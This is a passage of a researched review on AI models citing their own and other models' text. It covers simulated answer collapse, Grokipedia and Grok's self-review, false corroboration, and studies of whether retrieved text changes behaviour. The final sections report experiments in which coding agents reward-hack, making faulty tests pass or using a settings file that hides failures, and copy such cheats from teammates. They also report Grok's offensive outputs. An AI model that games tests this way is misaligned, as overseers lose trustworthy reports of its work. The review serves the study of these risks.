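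| Replace one | GPT-5.2 Chat | 3.0% → 88.1% (101) | 21.1% → 94.7% (57) |
| Replace one | Gemini 3 Pro | 3.3% → 80.0% (60) | 6.7% → 68.9% (45) |
| Replace one | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.7% → 91.7% (60) | 11.1% → 97.8% (45) |
| Search | GPT-5.2 Chat | 2.0% → 77.2% (101) | 31.6% → 75.4% (57) |
| Search | GPT-5.2 | 7.0% → 73.9% (742) | 7.8% → 83.3% (102) |

Across all the simulations, the collapsed share rose from about 8% to 79.6%, reaching 75% in the search design and 88% in the other two combined. The two large sets in the last row might slightly overstate collapse. To save money, the researchers stopped a simulation once all the sampled pairs had matched for four rounds in a row, and some of those answers might have diverged again later. But the smaller search sets ran without this rule and ended with similar rates, so stopping early probably made little difference.

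All three companies' models collapsed. Gemini 3 Pro collapsed less often, but most of the confidence intervals overlapped when Druck and Smith compared the models on the same questions. Gemini and Claude also started from different pages than GPT-5.2 Chat. Gemini may have collapsed less often because it names more things. In GPT-5.2's search simulations, questions whose first answers named more things were less likely to collapse (a correlation of −0.34). But Claude collapsed about as often as GPT-5.2 Chat, even though it also named more things.

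The researchers report that answers did not collapse in their control without self-authored articles, but they give no figures. The control is also weak because, when no article is added, the references stay the same from round to round and nothing makes later answers more alike than earlier ones. It confirms that repeated questioning does not itself produce collapse, but a control that added a new page by another author in each round would have been more informative.

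### Why one article is enough

Collapse began with the first self-authored article, which had most of the immediate effect of replacing every reference. In the second round of the replace-one design, when one of the five to ten references was self-authored, 22.8% of comparison questions and 50.9% of general questions had already collapsed. In the replace-all design, where every reference was self-authored by then, the figures were 28.7% and 64.9%.

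Part of the reason is that all ten instances read the same article. In the first round, each answer is a separate random draw, and Squeezie appears in two of the ten. The software then turns one answer into an article, which has an 80% chance of leaving Squeezie out. In the next round, all ten instances read that article, and if they rely on it heavily, their answers will resemble it and therefore each other.

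Druck and Smith compare the process to rolling a die ten times and then reweighting it to match the results. There is a 16% chance that ten rolls include no twos, and the reweighted die could then never produce one. Retrieval is less likely to lose an answer permanently at first, because an original page that mentions Squeezie may still be in the context, but in the replace-one design that page eventually disappears.

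The models also exaggerated agreement among their references. When about five of ten references mentioned something, nearly all the answers did. A few articles with the same list can therefore make an item appear in nearly every answer instead of only some, even if the model gives those articles no more weight than other pages.

But the model did give its own articles more weight. In the second round of the replace-one design, the citation rate was 38.9% for self-authored articles, 9.4% for other AI-written pages and 7.4% for human-written ones. The paper does not define this rate, but it is probably each reference's share of all citations, because the rates for one article and about seven original pages add up to roughly 100%. If so, a self-authored article received about two to four times an equal share of the citations.

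Self-authored articles may be cited more often because they are better references. The researchers had GPT-5.2 score every reference from 1 to 5 on eight qualities. Self-authored articles scored 1.23 points higher for answering the question directly, 0.78 higher for relevance and 0.65 higher for organisation, and tied with original pages on accuracy. Among the 193 references with full marks for directness, relevance and organisation, the citation rate was 38.2% for self-authored articles and 13.3% for original pages.

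The researchers also fitted a linear regression to estimate the effect of authorship while holding all eight quality scores constant. Self-authorship raised the citation rate by 26 percentage points (95% interval 23 to 29), while authorship by another AI made no significant difference. Without adjusting for the scores, the gap between self-authored articles and original pages was about 31 points, so measured quality explains only about a sixth of it.

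In the search design, self-authored articles also made up a larger share of the retrieved passages than of the pool, perhaps because their text closely matched the question. Ranking could therefore add to the effect of citation.

### Self-preference or a page made for the question

Druck and Smith interpret the 26 points as a sign of self-preference, meaning that the model favours its own answer in its own style. But in a regression, the estimated effect of self-authorship also includes the effects of any other differences between these articles and the originals that the eight scores don't measure. For example, the model wrote each article after reading all the original pages, and wrote it to answer the same question it was then asked again. Such an article is a convenient summary of the other references, and a model might rely on it whoever wrote it.

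The AI-written pages among the originals are not a fair comparison, because they were not written from these references to answer this question. Nobody tested an article that another model or a person had written in the same way. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot separate the effects of an article's content and its style, and suggest testing other models' articles.

An older experiment gives some reason to think that fit to the question matters. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs are Biased Evaluators But Not Biased for Retrieval Augmented Generation*, had GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 answer questions using pairs of passages and say which passage they had used. When the model-written passage was only a rewrite of a human one, neither model strongly preferred its own text, choosing it 41% to 59% of the time, depending on the comparison. The order of the passages usually mattered more,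 and GPT-3.5 chose the first one up to 75% of the time.

The result changed when the models wrote passages directly from a question and its answer. GPT-3.5 then chose such passages 86% of the time on one set of questions and 75% on the other. GPT-3.5 wrote the passages in both experiments, so authorship alone cannot explain the difference. But Llama 2 chose such passages only 38% and 57% of the time, so the effect does not hold for every model. Chen and colleagues based these figures on a sample of only 100 passages, and both models are now several generations old.

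There is more research on models that judge text than on models that cite it. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to choose between summaries of news articles, and all three tended to favour their own. GPT-4 could also pick out its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. When the researchers trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own text better, the models' preference for it grew roughly in proportion. This suggests that style could play a part in the preference, although the researchers note that the correlation does not prove that recognition causes it.

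Some of the self-preference measured in such experiments comes from a flaw in the comparison. A judge that cannot solve a problem may also be unable to tell which of two answers is right, so it sometimes votes for its own wrong answer by chance. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) replaced the judge's wrong answer with an equally wrong one from another model and measured how much the vote changed. About half of the earlier findings they retested were no longer statistically significant. On a reading test, Llama 3.1 8B had voted for its own wrong answers 33.5% of the time, but it voted for other models' wrong answers even more often. On open-ended requests, Gemma 2 9B still preferred its own inferior answers by 22.9 points.

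A study of medical answers comes closest to the missing control. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models each answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to the same question, with authorship hidden. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven models did, and all eight models showed this bias. Random mistakes are unlikely to explain it, since they would push strong answers down as well as weak answers up.

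This makes it plausible that some self-preference would remain in Druck and Smith's experiment if every article were made for the question. But ranking medical answers is a different task from citing web pages, and the model may have favored its own answers because it agreed with the medical opinions in them. Similarly, in Żatuchin's reanalysis, the advantage for a model's own text was large only when the text contained the model's own answer.

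The 26 points are therefore best understood as the effect of an article that was written to fit the question and also contains the model's own answer. Who can cause collapse depends on how much of the effect is self-preference. If most of it comes from fit to the question, an article by a rival company's model, or by a marketer who studies what people ask chatbots, could have nearly the same influence. Collapse depends mainly on how often a model finds its own articles if self-preference explains most of the effect.

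To separate the two, researchers could give each model articles by GPT-5.2, Gemini and Claude, all written from the same original pages. They could also have the model write an article in its own style that defends a different answer. Simulating a question often cost $5 or more, so adding another model's articles to the replace-one design for the 101 comparison questions might cost around $500.

### Differences from the live web

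In Druck and Smith's simulations, only the model publishes new pages. They left out new human-written pages because they would have had to choose how many appear, how good they are and how well they rank. A search pool that started with ten pages would therefore be about three-quarters self-authored by round 30. On the web, new reviews and news reports would keep introducing other streamers. Diluting the self-authored articles might not prevent collapse, since just one among ten references had such a large effect, but the new pages could bring back options that had dropped out.

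The researchers also removed web addresses from the references to avoid bias, so the model could not easily tell an unknown blog from an established site. A live system that shows a model where each page comes from might give the blog less weight, but the simulations cannot show how much less.

Other design choices probably made collapse less likely. The researchers tried 68 set-ups while developing the method and found that collapse came faster when they used longer passages in the search design or did not expand answers into articles. In the final experiments, they used shorter passages and expanded the answers. They did not test instructions designed to keep answers varied.

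### Earlier simulations with several models

*Spiral of Silence* used questions with known answers, so it could track errors as well as sameness. The researchers took 200 questions from each of four collections and ran ten rounds in all, starting with a library of human-written documents. Five models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, first answered every question without searching, and the researchers added these answers to the library. In each later round, the models answered from documents found by a search method, and the researchers added the new answers too.

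After the first round, model-written text filled between 81% and 86% of the top five results from one neural retriever, and between 20% and 58% of those from BM25, the word-matching formula. After ten rounds, human-written text made up less than 10% of the top 50 results in all four collections. This was possible because the experiment added five new texts per question each round, which made 50 after ten rounds, just enough to fill the top 50.

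Between the first round and the last, the share of questions with a correct answer in the top five results fell by about a fifth in the two collections for which the main results give figures, but the models' answers stayed about as accurate as before. This happened because the questions separated into two groups. Nearly all the top results came to contain the right answer for questions the models answered correctly, and almost none did for questions they got wrong. In the later rounds, the models switched between right and wrong answers on fewer than 1% of questions from one round to the next.

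Average accuracy would therefore not show that the remaining errors had become harder to correct. This is more serious than a shorter list of streamers. The models were reading a mixture of their own text and text by the four others, so the result is evidence about AI-written text in general. All of those texts answered the question, which again leaves open how much of the effect depends on who wrote the text and how much on how well it fits the question.

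In the second of the earlier simulations, different companies' models grew more alike. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Web Dynamics*, had small models from Meta, DeepSeek and Mistral share a collection of posts about cryptocurrencies. It began with 20 posts, of which seven were positive, seven neutral and six negative. At each of 60 steps, every model read a random half of the collection and wrote one sentence about the future of Bitcoin, 40 times. One sentence from each model then went into the collection.

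The researchers converted the sentences into embeddings, averaged each model's embeddings and measured the distances between the averages. The combined distance fell from just over 20 to about 5. At the start, Meta's model predicted a stable price, DeepSeek's wrote about adoption by large companies, and Mistral's mentioned regulation and new digital currencies. By the end, all three wrote almost the same sentence about mainstream adoption, institutions, a growing user base, regulation, volatility and security.

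The software chose the posts at random, so this convergence did not require self-preference in retrieval or a search engine that favours AI text. A shared and increasingly synthetic collection was apparently enough. But the experiment covered one question and three small models, and about 90% of the posts were synthetic by the end. It also had no comparison in which the models kept reading without posting.

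Wang and colleagues supported the result with a mathematical stand-in. They represented each model as a mixture of bell curves, with weights that determine how often it draws from each curve. Every model updates its weights after reading a sample of the points that all the models have produced. Under simplifying assumptions, the expected difference between two models' weights changes in one step as follows:

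new difference ≈ old difference × (1 − 1/k)ᵏ

Here k is the number of points a model reads. For large k, the factor is about 0.37, so each step removes nearly two-thirds of the expected difference. The models approach each other because they all move towards the same average of past output.

The proof sketch then concludes that the typical distance between models also shrinks to zero. That does not follow in general, since positive and negative differences can cancel out in an average. It is plausible here because each model reads a larger sample at every step, so chance has less effect. The distance also fell close to zero in all five runs of a simple version with two curves.

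### Replication and agents

There appears to be no independent replication of Druck and Smith's study as of early December 2026. Replication matters here because the researchers have a commercial interest in AI search and ran nearly every question only once per set-up. Others can use the published data to check the calculations, but not to find out whether new simulations would give the same result. When Axios asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the findings in June, before the paper came out, both companies replied only that they keep improving their systems.

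Tests with agents are also missing. Graphite's *AI Search Collapse*, the company's own version of the study, listed agentic search as future work on 3 December 2026, along with tests of one model retrieving another's articles. In the existing simulations, the software chose the references and the model could not look for more. An agent could search again when several pages repeat the same list, and might find a page that disagrees. But it might open an article written by its own model and read it in full, and in the pilot experiments longer passages led to faster collapse.

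## How a model's errors and framings come back as sources

An error gains authority when someone publishes it without saying where it came from. In the pesto example, the café owner's chatbot links to the blogger's article as its source for "three weeks", but the article does not mention that the figure came from a chatbot. The figure now looks more reliable than it did in the first chat, although nobody has checked it.

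A framing, meaning the choice of what to mention, compare and leave out, can return in the same way. Suppose the chatbot's advice on storing pesto compares the fridge with the cupboard and leaves out the freezer. The blogger's article then covers the same two options, and so does the next instance's answer. Every sentence may be true, so a fact-checker checking each claim finds nothing to correct. Only someone who already knows that pesto freezes well would notice the gap.

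The documented cases include text by the same model, text by other models, and human writing about a model. The experiments on false claims used text that researchers had altered on purpose.

### Counting one answer several times

False corroboration means counting several pages with a common origin as independent confirmation. Bayes' rule shows how much this matters. Under the rule, a piece of evidence multiplies the odds on a claim by how much likelier the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

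Suppose a typical page gives "three weeks" with a probability of 80% if that figure is right and 20% if it is wrong. Each page then favours the figure 4 to 1. Starting from even odds, three independent pages give 4 × 4 × 4, or 64 to 1, a probability of 98%. But if two of the pages copied the third, they would repeat its figure whether it was right or wrong, so they add no evidence. The odds stay at 4 to 1, or 80%. Someone who mistakes the copies for independent pages expects to be wrong about once in 65 such cases but is wrong once in five.

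Readers seldom know whether pages share an origin, but even a small chance of it weakens the evidence considerably:

| Chance that all three pages share one origin | Odds on the claim | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 64 to 1 | 98% |
| 10% | 20 to 1 | 95% |
| 50% | 6.3 to 1 | 86% |
| 100% | 4 to 1 | 80% |

The odds fall so quickly because three independent pages would all be wrong less than 1% of the time. If three pages agree on a false claim, copying is a more likely explanation than independent error.

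An instance can count the same evidence twice after reading just one page written by its own model. If its weights alone give 4 to 1 odds that "three weeks" is correct, an article written from the same weights adds little evidence unless the blogger checked the figure. Counting the article as independent evidence would raise the odds to 16 to 1, or 94%, when 80% is justified.

### Grok as writer, source and reviewer

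Grokipedia is the clearest case of a model's text returning to the same model. Elon Musk's company xAI launched the encyclopedia in October 2025 as an alternative to Wikipedia. According to *Epistemic Substitution* (2025), xAI's model Grok writes and revises the articles and assembles their citations.

For *What did Elon change?* (2025), Triedman and Mantzarlis downloaded nearly all of Grokipedia's roughly 885,000 articles within days of its launch. They found 1,050 citations of conversations with Grok that users had shared publicly on X, and 232 citations of Grok's own X account. Together these are only about 3 in every 100,000 of Grokipedia's citations. The researchers use the term "LLM auto-citogenesis" for the pattern in which users prompt a model to write text on other sites and the same model, or one from the same family, then uses that text as a source. They could not tell whether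 the same version of Grok wrote both the cited text and the article citing it.

For example, the opening section of the article on Guy Verhofstadt, a former Belgian prime minister, said that a dioxin contamination scandal in 1999 had damaged public trust. The citation led to a conversation in which a user had asked Grok to "dig up some dirt" on Verhofstadt. Grok had ended its reply by describing the dirt as "some solid, some speculative". The sentence in the article included neither the request nor the warning. The scandal did happen, so a fact-checker might well accept the sentence. But its source was a list that Grok had compiled to make Verhofstadt look bad, and that selection carried over into an article that readers would expect to be balanced.

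Other Grokipedia articles differ from Wikipedia's in emphasis. Triedman and Mantzarlis found that the article on media bias in the United States opens with a "left-liberal slant" in major news outlets, while Wikipedia's opens with the history of the press. PolitiFact reports that Grokipedia often removes context and adds opinionated claims. These framings may come from xAI's instructions or from Grok's weights, and there is no evidence that they came from pages Grok had retrieved. Other systems can still retrieve them and treat them as an encyclopedia's view.

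Grok reviews changes to the articles too. CJR's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026) reports that Grok was making more than three-quarters of the suggested edits, and that it accepted two-thirds of its own suggestions and 70% of those from people. On 31 January 2026, Grok suggested adding to the article on Musk that he had never been mentioned in the files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, although files released the day before had mentioned him several times. Grok's reviews filter out some edits, but they will often miss its own false claims because the same model is judging what is plausible. PolitiFact notes that many articles nevertheless carry the label "Fact-checked by Grok".

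Corrections from readers depend on the same reviewer. Readers submit them through a form, and Lawfare (2026) describes a public queue in which each one should move from "in review" to a decision. The reviews stopped in April 2026. Masnick and Moody, of the blog Techdirt, quote Lawfare's test of the queue. The testers reported that the article on SpaceX did not mention the company's stock-market launch on 12 June. Other users' requests for the same addition, some made on 13 June, were still waiting. On 6 August, Techdirt described the pause as ongoing, so it lasted more than three months. Монахова, in *Grok снова начал проверять статьи в ИИ-энциклопедии Илона Маска*, reports that Grok later resumed its reviews, including reviews of the articles on Musk and Barack Obama. In November, Adair (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, still found many errors.

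### Text by other models

ChatGPT has cited Grokipedia, whose text is written by another company's model. Gizmodo's *LLM Brainrot Is Here* reports a Guardian test in which GPT-5.2 cited Grokipedia nine times in answering just over a dozen questions, on subjects such as Iran's political structures and the historian Richard Evans. Gizmodo got similar citations when it asked its own questions.

In ordinary use, such citations were much rarer. Storyboard18's *Elon Musk's Grokipedia begins surfacing in AI citations, raising accuracy concerns* reports the marketing firm Profound's estimate that Grokipedia received 0.01% to 0.02% of ChatGPT's daily citations, a share that had risen since mid-November 2025. It also reports that Ahrefs, another marketing firm, found Grokipedia in about 8,600 Gemini answers, 7,700 Copilot answers and 567 AI Overviews, but only two Perplexity answers. These counts depend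 on how many answers Ahrefs collected from each system, so they are a poor basis for ranking the systems. Ahrefs' *Wikipedia vs Grokipedia* reports 70 times as many citations for Wikipedia as for Grokipedia. These figures don't measure how often an assistant repeated an error, because a cited article may be accurate on the point in question.

The citations apparently fell before Grok stopped reviewing corrections. Stan Ventures (2026), a search marketing company, reports that Google began demoting Grokipedia's pages in February and March. By April, the site ranked in the top three for 7,103 search terms, down from a peak of 25,172. Citations in AI Overviews fell at nearly the same time, while those in ChatGPT had dwindled earlier. The company has an interest in concluding that AI citations follow Google rankings, and ChatGPT's earlier drop doesn't fit that conclusion well. But if the figures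 for AI Overviews are right, the change in ranking kept far more of Grokipedia's errors out of answers than correcting single articles could have.

In an earlier case, from 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot quoted COVID disinformation that ChatGPT had written, according to the AI Incident Database. Bing's chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, so both systems used OpenAI models, though not necessarily the same weights. The entry's title calls the text a "disinformation example", which suggests that someone had published it to show what ChatGPT could produce. A chatbot can therefore repeat false text from a page meant to warn about it if the system misses the context.

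### How factually.co makes its pages

The site factually.co publishes AI-written fact checks. In their audit of sources cited by chatbots, Allaham and Diakopoulos flagged 28 of its pages, the eighth-highest number for any site. Its homepage describes it as an "AI-powered research tool" and includes the line "Accuracy is hard." Media Bias Fact Check's *Factually* reports that a single developer created the site in November 2024 and funds it through donations.

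The blogger aphyr, in *The future of fact checking is lies, I guess*, describes how a user's question can become a public web page. A language model turns the question into search queries. The software runs up to three searches and passes the top nine pages to a pair of language models, which write the text. Search engines can then list the resulting page without anyone having decided to publish it.

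aphyr found two of these pages while looking for reports that US immigration agents had shot a Chicago pastor with pepper balls. One was the second result on the search engine Kagi. Both concluded that the available material did not support the story. Yet Fox News had reported it on 8 October 2025 under a headline that mentioned video of the shooting, and an official of the Department of Homeland Security had posted about it.

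Both pages limited their conclusions to the materials "provided". But the site's software had chosen those materials, and nine pages on other incidents are hardly evidence that this one did not happen. The heading "Fact check" makes a failed search look like a denial. A chatbot that cites either page may leave out the qualification. A user who then finds both factually.co pages may count them as two independent denials, although the same process produced both.

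Media Bias Fact Check rated factually.co "Mostly Factual" on 20 November 2025, with no failed fact checks on record at the time. aphyr's two examples show that serious errors occur on the site, but not how common they are. The post does not mention a correction of either page. It also does not identify the language models involved, so a chatbot that cites factually.co could be reading text written by its own model or by another.

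### People writing about a model

Human authors can turn a model's error into a source by reporting it. In March 2023, a user asked Google's new chatbot Bard how long it would take Google to shut it down. Bard answered that Google had already done so on 21 March, as Windows Central's *Google Bard says it's 'already shut down' in obvious mistake* reported. Microsoft's Bing chatbot then gave the same answer about Bard and cited a news article about the mistake.

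According to a summary quoted by Willison (2023), Bard had cited a comment on the forum Hacker News, where someone had joked about such a shutdown, and someone had also used ChatGPT to write fake news coverage of it. The joke therefore passed through Bard, a tweet about Bard's answer and a journalist's article before it reached Bing. The Verge's headline, *Google and Microsoft’s chatbots are already citing one another* (2023), leaves out the people in this chain. The article that Bing cited was accurate, but Bing presented as true a claim that the journalist had reported as false.

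The error did not last long. The week after Bard's launch, the journalist whose article Bing had cited described the episode in the past tense in Windows Central's *Google Bard and Bing Chat*, writing that Bard made the claim "for a moment".

Grok's searches about itself in July 2025 followed a similar pattern. Czopek (2025) reports in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that xAI told Grok over the 4 July weekend not to avoid politically incorrect claims. Grok then posted antisemitic comments on X and invoked Hitler. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), xAI traced the posts to several lines in Grok's instructions, including one that told Grok it was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct.

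By then people were sharing a meme in which Grok called itself "MechaHitler". According to an xAI statement of 15 July, quoted by Willison (2025), the company's new model, Grok 4, had no surname, so when users asked for one it searched the web and found the meme. A user's post of 13 July, reproduced by TechIssuesToday (2025), reports that the Grok 4 Heavy version gave its surname as "Hitler". The answer therefore appeared for at least two days before xAI changed the prompts to stop it. Finding the lines that had caused the original posts did not prevent this, because the meme was still online.

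The same statement describes a second problem. When users asked Grok 4 for its opinion, it searched for what xAI or Musk had said on the subject so it could align itself with the company. It treated pages about its maker as evidence of its own views. A model can usually check a page about the outside world against other information, but for questions about its own name or opinions, it may have only the search results.

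### When models adopt a false claim

How far such errors spread depends on whether an instance that would otherwise answer correctly adopts a false answer from a page it retrieves. *ClashEval* (2024) tested this with questions where either the model's own answer or the supplied document was right, but not both. When only the model was right, Claude Opus adopted the document's false answer in 31% of cases, Claude Sonnet in 40%, Gemini 1.5 in 49%, GPT-4o in 61% and GPT-3.5 in 63%. When only the document was right, the models kept their own wrong answer in just 4% to 7% of cases. All of these models are now several generations old.

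Pham and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, tested models by keeping each question the same and changing only the facts in the context, which came from the database Wikidata. Given false facts, the models usually failed even on questions they answered correctly with no context. Qwen3.5 gave the right answer 8.2% of the time and Llama 3.1 12.0%. But Llama usually did not adopt the false facts. It mostly declined to answer, and gave a wrong answer only about 20% of the time.

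Some methods for handling such conflicts led to more wrong answers. One of them, AdaCAD, gives the context more weight the more it changes the model's predictions. With this method, Llama answered 70% of the same questions wrong. The size of the change shows that the model and the context disagree, but not which of them is wrong. For Llama, the change was almost the same size whether the model's own answer was right (0.375) or wrong (0.367).

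Pham and Tran argue that a system needs two other pieces of information: how often contexts are right in the setting where it works, and evidence about each source separately. Bayes' rule combines them:

odds for the context over the model = (how often the context is right in conflicts / how often the model is right in conflicts) × (probability of the evidence if the context is right / probability of the evidence if the model is right)

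Suppose that the context is right in 60% of conflicts and the model in 30%, which favours the context 2 to 1. If the model also gives the same answer every time someone asks, and such consistency is six times as common when the model is right, the odds become 2 to 6, or 3 to 1 for the model. (The figures are invented.)

To get evidence of this kind, the researchers had each model write six sets of notes on what it knew before it answered. They counted how often each note recurred, because a model tends to repeat what it knows more consistently than what it guesses. A system built on these notes gave the right answer despite false facts 67.0% of the time with Qwen and 32.2% with Llama. It did not help where the model lacked the knowledge. Earlier research that Pham and Tran review also found that models follow a document more readily when their own belief is weak.

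These experiments test claims that contradict the model's own answer, which is only part of what happens in the retrieval loop. Suppose a model wrongly answers "three weeks" in 30% of chats and correctly answers "five days" in the rest. For the 70% of instances that would have been right, the blogger's article makes the kind of false claim that *ClashEval* tested. If they adopted it at Claude Opus's rate of 31%, the share of wrong answers would rise from 30% to 52%. At GPT-4o's rate of 61%, it would rise to 73%. This assumes that the other 30% keep their wrong answer, which is likely if the only page they read confirms it.

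Asking the model several times would help with an error like this one, because its answers would disagree, showing that it was unsure. But if the model answered "three weeks" every time, the system would take the repeated answers as evidence that the model knew, and would find no conflict between them and the article.

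## Whether retrieved text changes behaviour as well as beliefs

An instance that reads "three weeks" on the blogger's page may give bad advice about pesto, but it will still answer a question about milk or repair a program much as it would have otherwise, because it has only picked up a false fact. A change in disposition, a lasting tendency to act in a certain way, would show in other tasks too. If an agent reads another agent's account of bypassing a check and then starts bypassing different checks in unrelated tasks, correcting a fact will not help.

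In many cases, an agent might copy a trick from the retrieved text for the task at hand and behave normally afterwards. Most experiments measure this kind of copying. Fewer test whether the behaviour carries over to other tasks or continues once the text is no longer in the context.

An account of the bypass could affect an agent's conduct by containing code for the agent to imitate, or by mentioning that the code passed review, which makes the practice look accepted. It could also describe how models like the agent behave, for instance that they usually take such shortcuts, and the agent might then act as described. Attackers can also plant hostile instructions for AI agents in web pages, which is a separate security problem. Retrieval can weaken safety training even when the pages contain none of these. *Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (2025) reports this effect for searches of the open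 web, and *Relevance as a Vulnerability* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) reports it even for pages that warn against the harmful practice.

### Examples to imitate

Emergent misalignment is when training a model on bad behaviour in one narrow area makes it misbehave in unrelated ones. Afonin and colleagues (2025) reported that a few examples in the context can have a similar effect without training. Their prompts showed a series of questions with harmful answers and left the last answer blank for the model to fill in. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, point out that this layout both exposes the model to harmful text and invites it to continue in the same way.

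To separate the two, Liu and colleagues placed eight pieces of reckless advice about finance or extreme sports before each of 64 test questions. They presented the same wording either as earlier answers to continue from or as documents to consult. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave misaligned answers about 30 percentage points more often when the advice appeared as earlier answers. When it appeared as documents, the rate stayed below 1%.

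The gap remained on 35 questions unrelated to money, physical risk, medicine or crime. The finance advice led to misaligned answers 28.6% of the time when presented as examples and 1.1% when presented as documents. One question was about feeling isolated after moving abroad. Given the examples, the model recommended cutting off the person's social support to force them to adapt, but given the same advice as documents, it suggested learning the language gradually and building a community.

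This is reassuring because a web page normally reaches a model as a document to consult, but the protection depends on the prompt. When the researchers told Gemini to continue in the style of the finance documents, the rate of misaligned answers rose from 0% to 68.0%. The same instruction had no such effect with safe documents of matching length, so the effect required both the harmful content and the instruction to continue in its style.

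The source of the text also affected some models more than others. When the advice appeared as Grok 4.1's own earlier answers, with an instruction to continue, 35.2% of its answers were misaligned for finance and 19.0% for sports. When the same advice came from a tool, as search results usually do, the rate was below 2%. Gemini followed the pattern in both cases. Text marked as its own had more influence on Grok, but web pages written by the same model have no such mark.

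Liu and colleagues also ran a retrieval test. They mixed harmful documents with an equal number of safe ones and had software fetch eight for each question. When the prompt presented these documents as evidence, 1.0% of answers about finance and 2.6% of answers about sports were unsafe. With an instruction to continue the documents' pattern, the figures rose to 18.8% and 54.5%. The finance documents had little effect beyond their own subject. Across the full set of questions, they produced misaligned answers only 4.5% of the time even with the instruction, which was not significantly different from zero.

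GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 showed no such effect. The advice came from existing datasets, so these results don't show what a model does with text it wrote itself.

The line between a document and an example is less clear for a programming agent, because an agent searching for a way to make a test pass is looking for a method to copy. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained small open models until they learned to trick the program that graded their code. They then gave some of this code to other agents as reference material for different problems. The table shows how often those agents submitted the same kind of cheat when the reference code used a settings file that makes failed tests appear to pass.

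| Model reading the code | 3 references | 10 references |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 51.5% | 84.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.1% | 76.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9.2% | 40.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.1% | 17.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.8% | 0.4% |

A different trick, which ended the test run early and signalled success, spread much less. No model adopted it more than 28% of the time. The researchers suggest this is because the settings file looks like an ordinary part of a test setup, while a bare exit command has no obvious place in a solution.

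Hu and colleagues then built chains in which each agent read only the previous agent's code. All the agents after the original source ran on the same model, so from the second of these agents onward, each read text written by its own model, although the software supplied it directly. On hard problems, cheating persisted in several chains after the source had gone. In the Gemini 3.1 Pro chains, the code also included increasingly frequent and persuasive justifications for exiting early. On the full set of problems, honest solutions generally diluted the cheats. Nobody compared these chains with ones in which each agent ran on a different model, so it is unknown whether shared authorship made any difference.

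### Signs that a practice is accepted

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code would always fail it. The instructions forbade any special treatment of the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer for that one input.

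Most of the experiments used a single model, gpt-5.6-luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could open a file containing their teammates' earlier code, with each piece labelled accepted or rejected. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. For GPT-4.1, a single accepted cheat in the file raised the rate from 9% to 86%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. This may not generalise to other versions of Claude, since Claude Opus 4.7 readily copied cheats in Hu and colleagues' experiments.

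Several variations suggest that approval matters. When Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. In another variation, agents worked alone and saw no one else's work, but a sentence saying that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests led 30 of 68 to cheat. Without that sentence, only 4 of 68 agents with an empty team file cheated.

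A cheat can also lead other agents to cheat when a reviewer has rejected it, because it still shows them how to pass the test. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw one in the file also cheated.

Vaid also tested whether cheating spreads without labels, in 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the code of six neighbours, and one planted agent cheated in every round. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. The spread depended heavily on the task. On the first problem, the share of agents who cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, but on the second, none of 3,055 agents cheated. In a separate experiment, seeing honest teammates fail the test raised cheating from 0% to 14%, so some agents in the networks may have cheated without copying anyone.

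A page found by search would differ from a teammate's accepted work. In these teams, the teammate's file was in the agent's own working folder, contained working code for the same faulty test, and had labels from the system that would judge the agent. A web page would usually come from a stranger and describe another problem, and at most it could contain a report that somebody else's system had accepted the trick.

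In the closest match from Vaid's experiments, agents working alone saw a working cheat as a code snippet with no named author. Cheating rose from 4 of 60 agents to 12 of 60, an increase of 13 percentage points (95% interval roughly 1 to 25). The snippet fitted the agent's problem exactly, so an ordinary web page might have less effect. Attributing the snippet to a teammate whose work had been accepted made no difference. This suggests that the much higher cheating rates in teams came from something other than the author's identity, perhaps the statement of how the system accepted work.

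Earlier gpt-5.6-luna agents wrote the planted cheats in many of these experiments, so the agents reading them read text by their own model. They copied these cheats in 48 of 84 cases, but copied cheats written by the experimenters in only 11 of 84. This could reflect self-preference, but the two sets of code may have differed in other ways, and no condition used a cheat by another company's model. Agents copied a cheat slightly less often when it was presented as their own earlier attempt (72 of 84) than when it was presented as a teammate's (84 of 84).

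Warnings from honest agents also reduced cheating. With one unlabelled cheater in view, 61 of 80 agents cheated. This fell to 12 after one warning in the team chat and to 2 after two. But when the file had labelled the cheat as accepted, 82% still cheated after a warning. A page explaining why a trick is wrong might help if it appears beside the account of the trick. Its position could matter, though, because an honest agent's note in the file of past work had almost no effect.

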